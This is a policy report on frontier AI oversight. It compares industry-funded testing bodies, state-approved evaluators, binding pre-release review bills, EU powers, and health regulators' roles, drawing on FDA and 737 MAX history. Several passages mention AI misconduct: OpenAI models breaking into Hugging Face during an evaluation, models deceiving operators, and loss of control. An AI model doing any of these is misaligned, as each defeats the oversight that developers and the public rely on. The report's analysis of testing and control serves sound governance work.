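- Who handles findings that are themselves dangerous? A report on how a model helps to attack a power grid would be useful to an attacker. The body would also hold early access to every leading developer's models, which would make it a prime target for spies.
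- Why would anyone else trust it? Allied governments may not accept an American body that industry pays for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- How will it get models and skilled staff? Developers now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and most of the experts work for private companies.
- What can its tests establish? Models outgrow benchmarks and change after testing, and testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are.

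FINRA's experience is mainly relevant to the problem of independence. It offers less guidance on security or on interpreting test results, because a broker's records can't be used as a weapon if they leak, and accountants have had a long time to agree on how to read them.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three parts from the start, each with its own organisations and funding. One group would write the safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could not fund this work. They would instead pay for infrastructure, the shared software and equipment that testers need, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that already runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, with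 a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

This differs from Hassabis's plan, under which the body would choose the benchmarks, use them to decide which models it covers, and then help test those models. For example, a specification might say that a model must not give a novice meaningful help in making a pathogen. Under Hassabis's plan, people who knew that a member's new model was close to failing could help decide what "meaningful" meant. The three-way split would have them work to a definition that somebody else had already written.

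However, shared infrastructure can influence what evaluators test. If developers build testing software that works well for short conversations but badly for agents that work for days, evaluators will tend to test short conversations. Public-interest evaluators would need their own money and engineers to test what the shared tools leave out. Nguyen and colleagues are also clearer about who should pay for specifications and infrastructure than about who should pay the evaluators. They do recommend that companies commit money and access together for several years, including access to models the companies use only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either.

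None of the three groups would decide whether to release a model. The split would give better evidence to whoever does, but it leaves open whether that should be the company, the standards body or a government agency.

### Governments that approve private evaluators

Several US states have moved towards another version of private testing, with no single standards body. It relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private evaluators that government has approved to assess AI developers or their systems. A country could have a dozen of them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares IVO laws and bills as they stood in October 2026, and the table draws on its summary.

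| Measure | Status | Who approves the evaluators | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection; pilot with up to five | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No authority named | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
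| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Yes, very large frontier developers, every six months |

California gives AI evaluators official status and Illinois requires audits, but neither state does both. Under California's SB 813, evaluators can earn that status by demonstrating "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but developers don't have to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Illinois requires the largest developers to undergo an outside audit of catastrophic risks by an auditor who is "competent" and "financially independent" of them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, however, the law doesn't authorize anyone to approve auditors. If a developer hired a small consultancy founded by one of its former employees, no Illinois office would have to approve the choice first.

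Illinois's annual audits are also a poor fit for testing before release. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a developer could release six between audits. They argue that a finding should apply only to the version that evaluators examined. On that view, a good audit in January would mean little for a model released in June, unless the auditor had examined the company's general procedures.

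Developers need some reason to use an evaluator where the law doesn't require it. Connecticut offers one by letting a company that passes use the result as supporting evidence if somebody sues it. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would instead protect the evaluators, making them immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might encourage new firms to enter the field, but it would also remove a reason for evaluators to be careful.

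Kalkar and colleagues propose a fuller system. Suppose a developer's new model must be tested for whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Approved evaluators submit plans that state what they will test and what evidence they need. An independent committee picks an evaluator and pays it from a fund to which companies must contribute. The developer can object that the evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks the right skills, but it can't choose a friendlier one. This is meant to avoid the problem with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could choose whichever agency gave the better rating.

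If the developer withholds records, an arbitrator decides whether it must hand them over. The evaluator can report that the evidence was insufficient if it is still missing at the end, and this does not count as a pass. The evaluator's findings then go to regulators and courts, who decide what to do about them.

The design closes many of the loopholes in the state laws, but it needs many new institutions. The paper acknowledges that the approving body, the fund's administrator and the organisations that would certify individual evaluators mostly don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

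Having several evaluators would also provide less diversity than one might expect. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that the pool of qualified people is small, overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and shares many of their assumptions about risk. Evaluators that all recruited from this pool could miss the same danger.

### Expertise and influence over the tests

A strong argument for an industry-funded body is its ability to hire. Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power and people who understand how such models work. Hassabis wants substantial industry funding to pay for both, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that expertise has moved into private companies.

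Recent events in Washington support part of the case for a private body. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead the US testing centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. A private body would be freer to hire people like Burns and would not be bound by government pay scales.

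But government can hire at least some such people. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of government, and its red team has found weaknesses in every system it tested. Burns's case is also more about politics than pay, because the administration had found a candidate with industry experience and then decided against him. Industry funding need not give companies influence either, since a government could collect a compulsory levy from them and spend it on its own testers. A private body mainly adds freedom in hiring.

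The objection is that the companies supplying the money and staff would also shape the tests. Without falsifying anything, developers could recommend tests that their models already handle well, or argue that a difficult one isn't ready. They could also set the frontier threshold low enough to burden a smaller rival, which is close to what Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk feared. Hassabis's plan would give developers a chance to influence the tests, because they would be consulted on the first ones, and whether the system became compulsory would depend on those tests.

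FINRA's record gives this objection some support. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over investors, and Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said its fines were too low to change how some large firms behave. He also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA labelled no firms as "restricted" in the first year it had the power to label high-risk firms this way. SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, and it worked from public records, so its list is open to dispute. Still, the example shows that an industry-funded regulator can leave a new power unused.

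Company engineers can probably do the most good, and the least harm, by building testing tools and explaining how their models work. The risk is much greater when they help decide what counts as a pass, so a body could use their technical skills but exclude them from that decision.

The new body's first year could show which side is closer to the truth, if someone planned the comparison in advance. To check the claim about expertise, the new body and the US government centre could test the same models without seeing each other's results. If the industry-funded testers repeatedly found serious flaws that the government's testers missed, the case for paying for a separate body would be strong. If the two found much the same things, the government could expand its own centre instead.

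Secret tests would help to measure the companies' influence. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in a test that developers helped to write, but only 80% in a test of similar difficulty that they have never seen. A similar gap across several developers would suggest that the shared tests overstated the models' safety. The body should also record each test that its staff proposed and then dropped or weakened, the reason, and any member that objected. Any one test might have been dropped because it was bad, but it would be hard to find an innocent explanation for a run of dropped tests, all in areas where the largest contributors' models performed poorly.

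The same evidence could determine when review becomes compulsory. Hassabis would make review compulsory once the tests prove "effective and robust". People outside the companies would need to define those words before the first model is submitted for testing, because otherwise the members could wait for the results and then dispute the definition.

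## A public agency that can delay or block a release

Hassabis would eventually let a privately run body keep a model off the US market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and several members of Congress would give that power to the government instead.

Their case starts with the limits of advice. If a developer ignores a warning and launches anyway, the testers have protected nobody.

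Competition makes that outcome more likely. Two developers might have new models that share a dangerous weakness, which each would need a month to fix. Each would rather they both wait than both launch. But each does better by launching, whatever the other does, because it gains customers if its rival waits and avoids losing them if its rival launches. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies, each of which would fall behind if it slowed down alone. More than 1,200 of their employees had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. A law that made both developers wait would keep them from losing customers to each other by delaying, though they could still lose customers to companies it didn't cover.

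Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, has made a simpler version of the argument. He said in a statement from his office that good actors had worked with the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm".

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei published his plan in June 2026, about a month before Hassabis published his. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are "essential to the modern economy, but capable of killing large numbers of people" when companies design or operate them badly. He would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify the design of an airliner before it can carry passengers. The plan has these main parts:

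- A qualified third party tests every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers.
- The government can block or deter deployment if, in light of those tests, the model presents unacceptable risks. It can use this power only for the four listed dangers, and the law must guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
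- The tester can be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

Amodei previously supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices. He thought it was too early to write detailed rules because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and he still considers this a serious problem. In his experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, requirements that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks were never included. Congress can't revise a law as easily as a company can revise its policy. An agency could update the tests itself, but this would give it more of the discretion that Amodei wants to limit.

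Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside his essay, in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The agency could step in when:

1. the developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation
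2. the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result
3. the evaluator did not get enough time or access
4. the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards running

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent abuse of these powers. One would require the agency to sue for any of these remedies, with temporary orders available if the danger is imminent. Another would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

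Anthropic's framework would give an agency much weaker power than the FAA has. An aircraft maker needs FAA approval before it can put a new airliner into service. Under the framework, a developer could release a model without approval, and the outside evaluator would review a risk report that might appear only twice a year. A dangerous model could be on the market for months before the agency had grounds to act. If the developer and the evaluator both missed the danger, an agency that couldn't use its own assessment would have no grounds to act. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarised the plan as a federal power to block a release "from Day 1", but Anthropic's text lets policymakers begin with a lighter approach.

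A bill that surfaced in October follows the framework closely, and an Anthropic spokesperson welcomed the resemblance. Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which relays reports by Reuters and Politico, says the government could stop a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. No official could suspend a model alone, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge. Imminence would be hard to show, because testers can establish that a model would help someone attack a power grid but will rarely know that someone is about to try.

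### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that comes closer to approval in advance. MeriTalk describes how the American AI Security Act would work:

1. The Commerce Department writes rules that define which models the law covers, in coordination with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials.
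2. Before a covered model's first release, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The developer does the same before deploying a substantially modified version.
3. The NSA has 30 days to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can extend the review by another 30 days, but only once, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.
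4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it can deploy the model.
5. If the government doesn't complete the review in time, the developer can deploy the model anyway.

Gottheimer chose the NSA because he thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His list of dangers is shorter than Amodei's and leaves out loss of control.

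Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March 2027 and hopes to launch it on 1 April. In the third week, NSA testers discover that the model can write working attacks on the software that runs water plants. On 31 March the agency recommends a filter to block such requests and asks the developer to offer the model's strongest cyber functions only to customers whose identity it has checked. The developer needs two weeks to do both and launches on 14 April. Someone would have to confirm that the filter works, and Commerce's rules could provide for the NSA to repeat the failed tests.

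Now suppose the same model arrives on the same day, but the NSA's specialists are still working on models that three other developers submitted in February. On 31 March the agency extends the review. By 30 April its testers have finished the biological tests but barely started on industrial software. The developer launches on 1 May, and neither it nor the government knows that the model can still write the same attacks.

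The NSA would have the same legal powers in both cases, and only its staff's workload would differ. Congress could therefore weaken the law by underfunding the agency, without amending the law itself. A developer would also have a reason to answer the testers' questions slowly. The rules could discourage this by pausing the review period whenever the NSA was waiting for information.

Congress could reverse the default and forbid release until the review is complete. An overworked agency would then hold up harmless models, possibly for months. That would be expensive, but developers would complain loudly, which might get the agency more staff. Under the present bill, a missed deadline would cause no obvious trouble until something went wrong.

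### Other bills in Congress

The failed *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an AI Safety Review Office and banned developers from deploying risky models (AGORA, 2024). Senate negotiators returned to the idea in September 2026 with a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

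Two House bills would give federal officials powers beyond delaying or blocking a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

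These wider powers matter because a model can do harm before release. In July, OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, according to another page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A review that began 30 days before launch could easily have started too late to prevent the break-in.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its unfinished bills lapse with it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has said that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell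 & Moring, 2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act lets officials restrict a frontier model, though developers don't need permission to launch one. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

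The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk to the whole EU market, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

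This approach avoids a queue before every launch, and officials can use what they learn from a model's real users. It works badly for models that anyone can download, because an order to withdraw the model can't retrieve the copies people already have. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only months, so there is little evidence of how it would treat a large American developer that refused to cooperate.

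| Law or proposal | When officials can act | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Before release | Make release depend on the developer carrying out NSA recommendations | Developer can release if the review is late |
| Anthropic's framework | After a listed violation | Seek fines, a ban on further models, or limits on models in use | Agency may need a court order and may not use its own risk assessment |
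| October bill | When danger is foreseeable and imminent | Ask a judge to stop release or use | High threshold of harm |
| FRONTIER Act | When catastrophic risk is imminent | Suspend or restrict development | Developer can proceed until risk is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | When the government considers a model too dangerous | Order a shutdown or slowdown | Covers only large developers and costly models |
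| EU AI Act | Mostly after release | Evaluate, restrict, withdraw, fine | No approval before release |

### Deadlines at the Food and Drug Administration

Drug regulators have much more experience with binding review, including with deadlines. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency committed to finishing most reviews by set dates. The target for an ordinary new drug was twelve months at first and later ten.

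In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA began to approve many more drugs in the last weeks before a review deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times, looking at what happened once patients were taking them.

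| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. The intervals are very wide because few drugs have such problems, so the true effect could be small or very large.

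FDA staff disputed the findings in a letter to the journal. They reported errors in the data and found no significant association in their own analysis. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but stood by the main conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other researchers again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines.

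The deadlines may not have caused all of these problems. Reviewers might take longest over the most doubtful drugs, so those drugs would reach the deadline and have problems more often. But the bunching of approvals is good evidence that deadlines change how reviewers behave.

The American AI Security Act would probably put its reviewers under more pressure than FDA reviewers face. An FDA reviewer who still has doubts on the last day can decline to approve the drug, and a company whose review runs late has to keep waiting. An NSA tester who runs out of time would lose the chance to stop the model's release. The tester might write hurried recommendations just to have something in place, or skip the slowest tests.

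### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Amodei's chosen model, the FAA, has a different weakness. It doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so US law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid them and controlled their careers, while an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw their work.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2016, late in development, Boeing allowed the software to move the tail's control surface about four times as far as in the original design and to act at lower speeds. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

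An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough, partly because Boeing had scattered information about it across many documents. In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency knew of concerns but did not pass them on. The committee also cited an internal 2016 survey in which 39% of employees in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The Transportation Department's inspector general also concluded in 2021 that FAA engineers knew little about the changes to the software.

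Delegation was only part of the failure. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

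An AI agency would probably have to delegate too, because developers employ so many of the people who understand frontier models. Amodei's outside evaluators would be more independent than Boeing's employees because they would not work for the company under review. But they would still start from the developer's own tests and risk reports, and could miss whatever the developer left out.

The history of MCAS is especially relevant to changes made late in development. A developer might submit a model to the NSA and then, in the third week of the review, give it the ability to run for days without supervision. The American AI Security Act requires a new review after a "substantial" modification. If the developer decides what counts as substantial, it will be judging the importance of its own changes, as Boeing did. Congress tightened the FAA's rules in December 2020, partly by requiring the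 agency to approve the individual employees of manufacturers who act on its behalf. An AI law could require developers to report every change during a review and let the testers judge which ones matter.

### Delay, large firms and political misuse

Critics of binding review worry first about delay. A 60-day review could take up the two months that usually separate a leading developer's releases. Hospitals and banks would also have to wait for a new model that they could use to find and repair flaws in their software. Amodei himself complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the FDA and its European counterpart, and he thinks this could hold back the benefits of AI in medicine.

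Supporters reply that 30 days is short, and that Gottheimer's deadline prevents the kind of delay that drug companies face. The law could also let trusted organisations that defend important systems use a model during its review, an arrangement much like the one planned in the June executive order. This reply is convincing if the agency has enough testers. But a foreign developer that sold its models only outside the United States would not have to wait, and American companies would lose some business to it.

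A second worry is that requiring approval would protect the largest companies. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated process. Startups and developers of open models would find it much harder. Anthropic's support for the idea deserves some suspicion for this reason.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes "release gate regulation", in which officials decide whether a model can be deployed after it has been tested independently. Only models trained with a very large amount of computing power would need this approval. Few companies can afford to train such models, and compliance would be a small part of their total cost. Anthropic's threshold of $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending would likewise exempt nearly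 every startup.

The answer depends on dangerous models remaining expensive to train, as Belfield acknowledges. If better methods let a small company train one cheaply, officials would have to either lower the threshold, which would burden small companies, or let the company release the model without a review.

The third objection is that politicians could use the power against companies they dislike. EFF, an American digital-rights group, describes how the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for autonomous killing or domestic spying. A court suspended the sanctions. An official with power over releases could punish a company less visibly, by continuing to find problems with its next model.

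Supporters can answer that governments already have ways to delay or block a release. After the June export controls on Anthropic's models, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is usually wary of regulation, argued that the episode strengthened the case for Congress to pass an AI governance law. A statute can set out who decides and on what grounds. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), both were unclear in June, and so was how the public would know that the decision was justified. Anthropic wants the law to require equal treatment of equally capable models and a fast appeal to the courts.

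These protections would work better under Anthropic's framework than under the American AI Security Act. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, and much of its evidence would be secret. A company that suspected bad faith would have trouble proving it, and a judge might be reluctant to second-guess an intelligence agency. The law could at least require the NSA to show its evidence to a judge in a closed hearing and to publish how long it spent on each developer's models.

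### How to tell whether binding review works

If Congress passed the American AI Security Act, researchers could compare how developers respond to binding findings and to advice. For example, the NSA could require fixes for cyber weaknesses, but the US centre at NIST could only advise on signs that a model deceived its operators. If, over two years, developers fixed 18 of 20 serious cyber weaknesses before launch but only 8 of 20 equally serious deception problems, that would be good evidence for binding review, provided the two kinds of problem were about equally hard to fix. Independent experts would have to rate severity and difficulty without knowing which findings were binding.

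The comparison needs a baseline from before the law. A public record of how developers respond to voluntary tests could provide one. If developers already fix nearly every serious weakness the tests find, a power to block releases would add little except delay.

Researchers should also measure the downsides of binding review. They could count how many days it delayed models that had no serious problem, and check whether developers became less willing to give testers versions without safeguards or to share their own worrying results. If developers fixed a larger share of the reported weaknesses but testers found far fewer, the public could end up less safe.

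Researchers could apply Carpenter's method to deadlines by comparing models that the NSA cleared in the last week of a review with those it cleared earlier, and counting how many dangerous weaknesses outsiders found in each group after launch. The NSA would review too few models in the first years for firm statistics. Even so, a handful of serious weaknesses, all in models that the NSA had cleared on the last day or had not finished testing, would be enough reason to change the deadline.

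## How health ministries and other sector regulators can gain standing

Reviewers under the American AI Security Act would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. A model that gave parents the wrong drug doses for their children could pass, because the reviewers would not have tested its answers about medicines.

Today's testing bodies have much the same focus. According to a March update by NIST (2026), the US centre runs automated tests of general skills such as mathematics and software engineering, in addition to its national security evaluations. Healthcare appeared in the update mainly as a topic for online roundtables on what keeps the sector from adopting AI.

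Medical-device law fills only part of the gap. It covers software and can require a manufacturer to show that a product is safe before selling it, but whether it applies depends largely on the purpose the manufacturer states. An app sold for detecting skin cancer is a medical device, but a general chatbot may not be, even if thousands of people ask it about moles every day.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, acknowledges that the boundary is unclear. Its *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used a chatbot for help with their mental health or wellbeing. The agency says device law may cover some of these chatbots but not others. In *Responsible AI for Health*, Peiling Yap describes consumer apps outside the device definition as a "regulatory grey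 zone". Yap is the chief scientist of HealthAI, a Geneva non-profit that helps governments regulate AI in health.

### What happens when people ask a chatbot for medical advice

The best evidence that this gap matters comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant received up to two of ten medical scenarios and had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

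The researchers randomly assigned some participants to one of three chatbots: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest were a control group and could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not a statistically significant difference from the control group.

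Part of the loss happened during the conversations.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The remaining errors came later, when participants left a correct suggestion out of their answers. Correct suggestions must have been hard to pick out, since the models suggested about two conditions per conversation and only a third of the suggestions were right. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

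Ordinary tests did not predict any of this. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 exam-style questions about the same conditions. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results.

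The study's participants were imagining an illness, and people who are really ill might try harder or panic. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details.

More recent evidence is worrying but less direct. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) examined the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The tool handled classic emergencies such as strokes correctly, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough. For example, it advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. When friends or relatives played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the tool's advice was much more likely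 to change, usually towards less urgent care.

No members of the public took part in that test, so it can't show whether people would have followed the advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a review of the research, found that evidence on chatbots for assessing symptoms still came mainly from people's reports of their own views and use. It is still unclear whether newer models have closed the gap between what a chatbot can answer and what its users learn from it.

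### Ministries and regulators

Calls to give "health" a role in testing can refer to a health ministry or to a medicines and devices regulator. A health ministry sets policy and, in many countries, pays for much of the health service. It can influence what hospitals buy and who may use patient records. A medicines and devices regulator judges particular products, and can refuse to approve one or have it withdrawn from the market. In China, the National Health Commission oversees how clinicians use AI, while a separate agency approves AI-enabled medical devices, as Yap sets out. Britain has a similar division between the Department of Health and Social Care and the MHRA.

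Health ministries and regulators can also have different interests. A minister who has promised to cut waiting lists with AI may want a new model in hospitals quickly, while a regulator that expects blame for any deaths may want to wait. A testing body that consulted only the ministry could easily miss the regulator's doubts.

### Six routes and one small update

A ministry or regulator could gain standing in at least six ways. A single example can show how they differ.

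Suppose a developer updates a popular chatbot to give shorter answers and ask fewer questions. A British parent asks it how much liquid paracetamol to give a four-year-old with a fever. Pharmacies there sell the syrup in two common strengths, with 120 mg or 250 mg in every 5 ml. The old version would have asked which bottle the parent had, but the new one immediately answers "10 ml". That is the usual dose of 240 mg if the parent has the weaker syrup, but 500 mg, about twice as much, if they have the stronger one. Repeating the higher dose for several days could damage the child's liver.

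An exam-style test would probably miss the change, because the question would state the syrup's strength and both versions of the model would answer correctly. Tests for cyber and weapons risks would miss it too.

| Route | Who grants it | What it allows | How others can ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right to be consulted | Legislature; ministers can grant a weaker form | Notice of a release, a view of the results and a formal opinion | Testers ask too late, or read the objection and carry on |
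| Board seat | Whoever sets up the testing body | A vote on budgets, priorities and senior appointments | Other members outvote it, or decisions on models never reach the board |
| Right to request tests | Legislature, or the testing body by agreement | The sector's own questions, put to an unreleased model | Testers give the request low priority, or the developer refuses access for it |
| Seconded staff with security clearance | The testing body and the home agency, with security officials | Early sight of models and results | Managers give them other work, or secrecy rules stop them from reporting back |
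| Control of purchasing and health data | Usually the ministry's existing powers | Conditions on contracts and on the use of records | The developer sells directly to the public and does without both |
| Existing product law | Legislature, in laws already in force | Demands for evidence, refusal of approval, recall | The developer states no medical purpose |

### Consultation and board seats

A right to be consulted is the easiest of these for a government to add to an existing scheme. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA must consult several named officials before deciding whether a model is covered. None of them represents health, but the president could add an official who does. A later president could undo that, so a right in statute is stronger.

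In the paracetamol case, the testing body would notify the MHRA that the new version gives shorter answers and asks fewer questions. A pharmacist there might think of the two bottles and object. The testers would have to consider the objection but would not have to act on it. A duty to answer in writing before the launch, and to publish the answer afterwards, would make ignoring the objection more embarrassing. This duty would not help if the developer thought the change too small to report, which is quite likely for an update that only shortens answers.

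A board seat gives influence earlier. If a health member persuaded the board in January to add questions with missing details to the standard tests, testers in June would have a good chance of noticing that the chatbot no longer asks about the bottle. But a board that meets every few months can't examine each update, and the health member might have one vote out of twelve. Seats that an industry-funded body reserved for allied governments or public-interest groups would have the same weaknesses.

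The closest existing example is a seat on the TRAINS Taskforce, a working group the US centre set up in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists one health body among the first members, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Members help with the centre's tests, work together on new ones, assess national security risks and take part in red-teaming.

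The NIH conducts and funds medical research, but the FDA, which is in the same department, regulates medicines and devices. The FDA was not among the taskforce's founding members or on the list that NIST gave in March 2026. By May the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, but NIST did not name the newcomers, so the FDA may have joined since.

The NIH seat still shows that the government first thought it needed health experts such as biologists who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus. One of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to national security agencies for their own use. An official worried about children's medicines would have to persuade the other members that the taskforce should consider the problem at all.

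### Requests for tests and seconded staff

In the paracetamol case, the right to request tests would probably help a regulator most. The MHRA could send the testing body 200 real questions from parents about medicines, without filling in the details the parents left out. The testers would put these questions to both the old and new versions of the chatbot. If the old version asked about the strength of the syrup in 180 conversations and the new one did so in 40, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. The test would take days, and the regulator would not need to see anything else about the model.

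A request can still fail. The testers may put the MHRA's questions behind a queue of cyber evaluations. A developer that gives access voluntarily may say that it agreed only to security tests. Confidentiality can also be an obstacle. NIST describes its memoranda with developers as providing for "confidential sharing of evaluation results" to improve safeguards and test methods. Depending on the exact terms, testers might need the developer's permission before telling a health regulator what they found.

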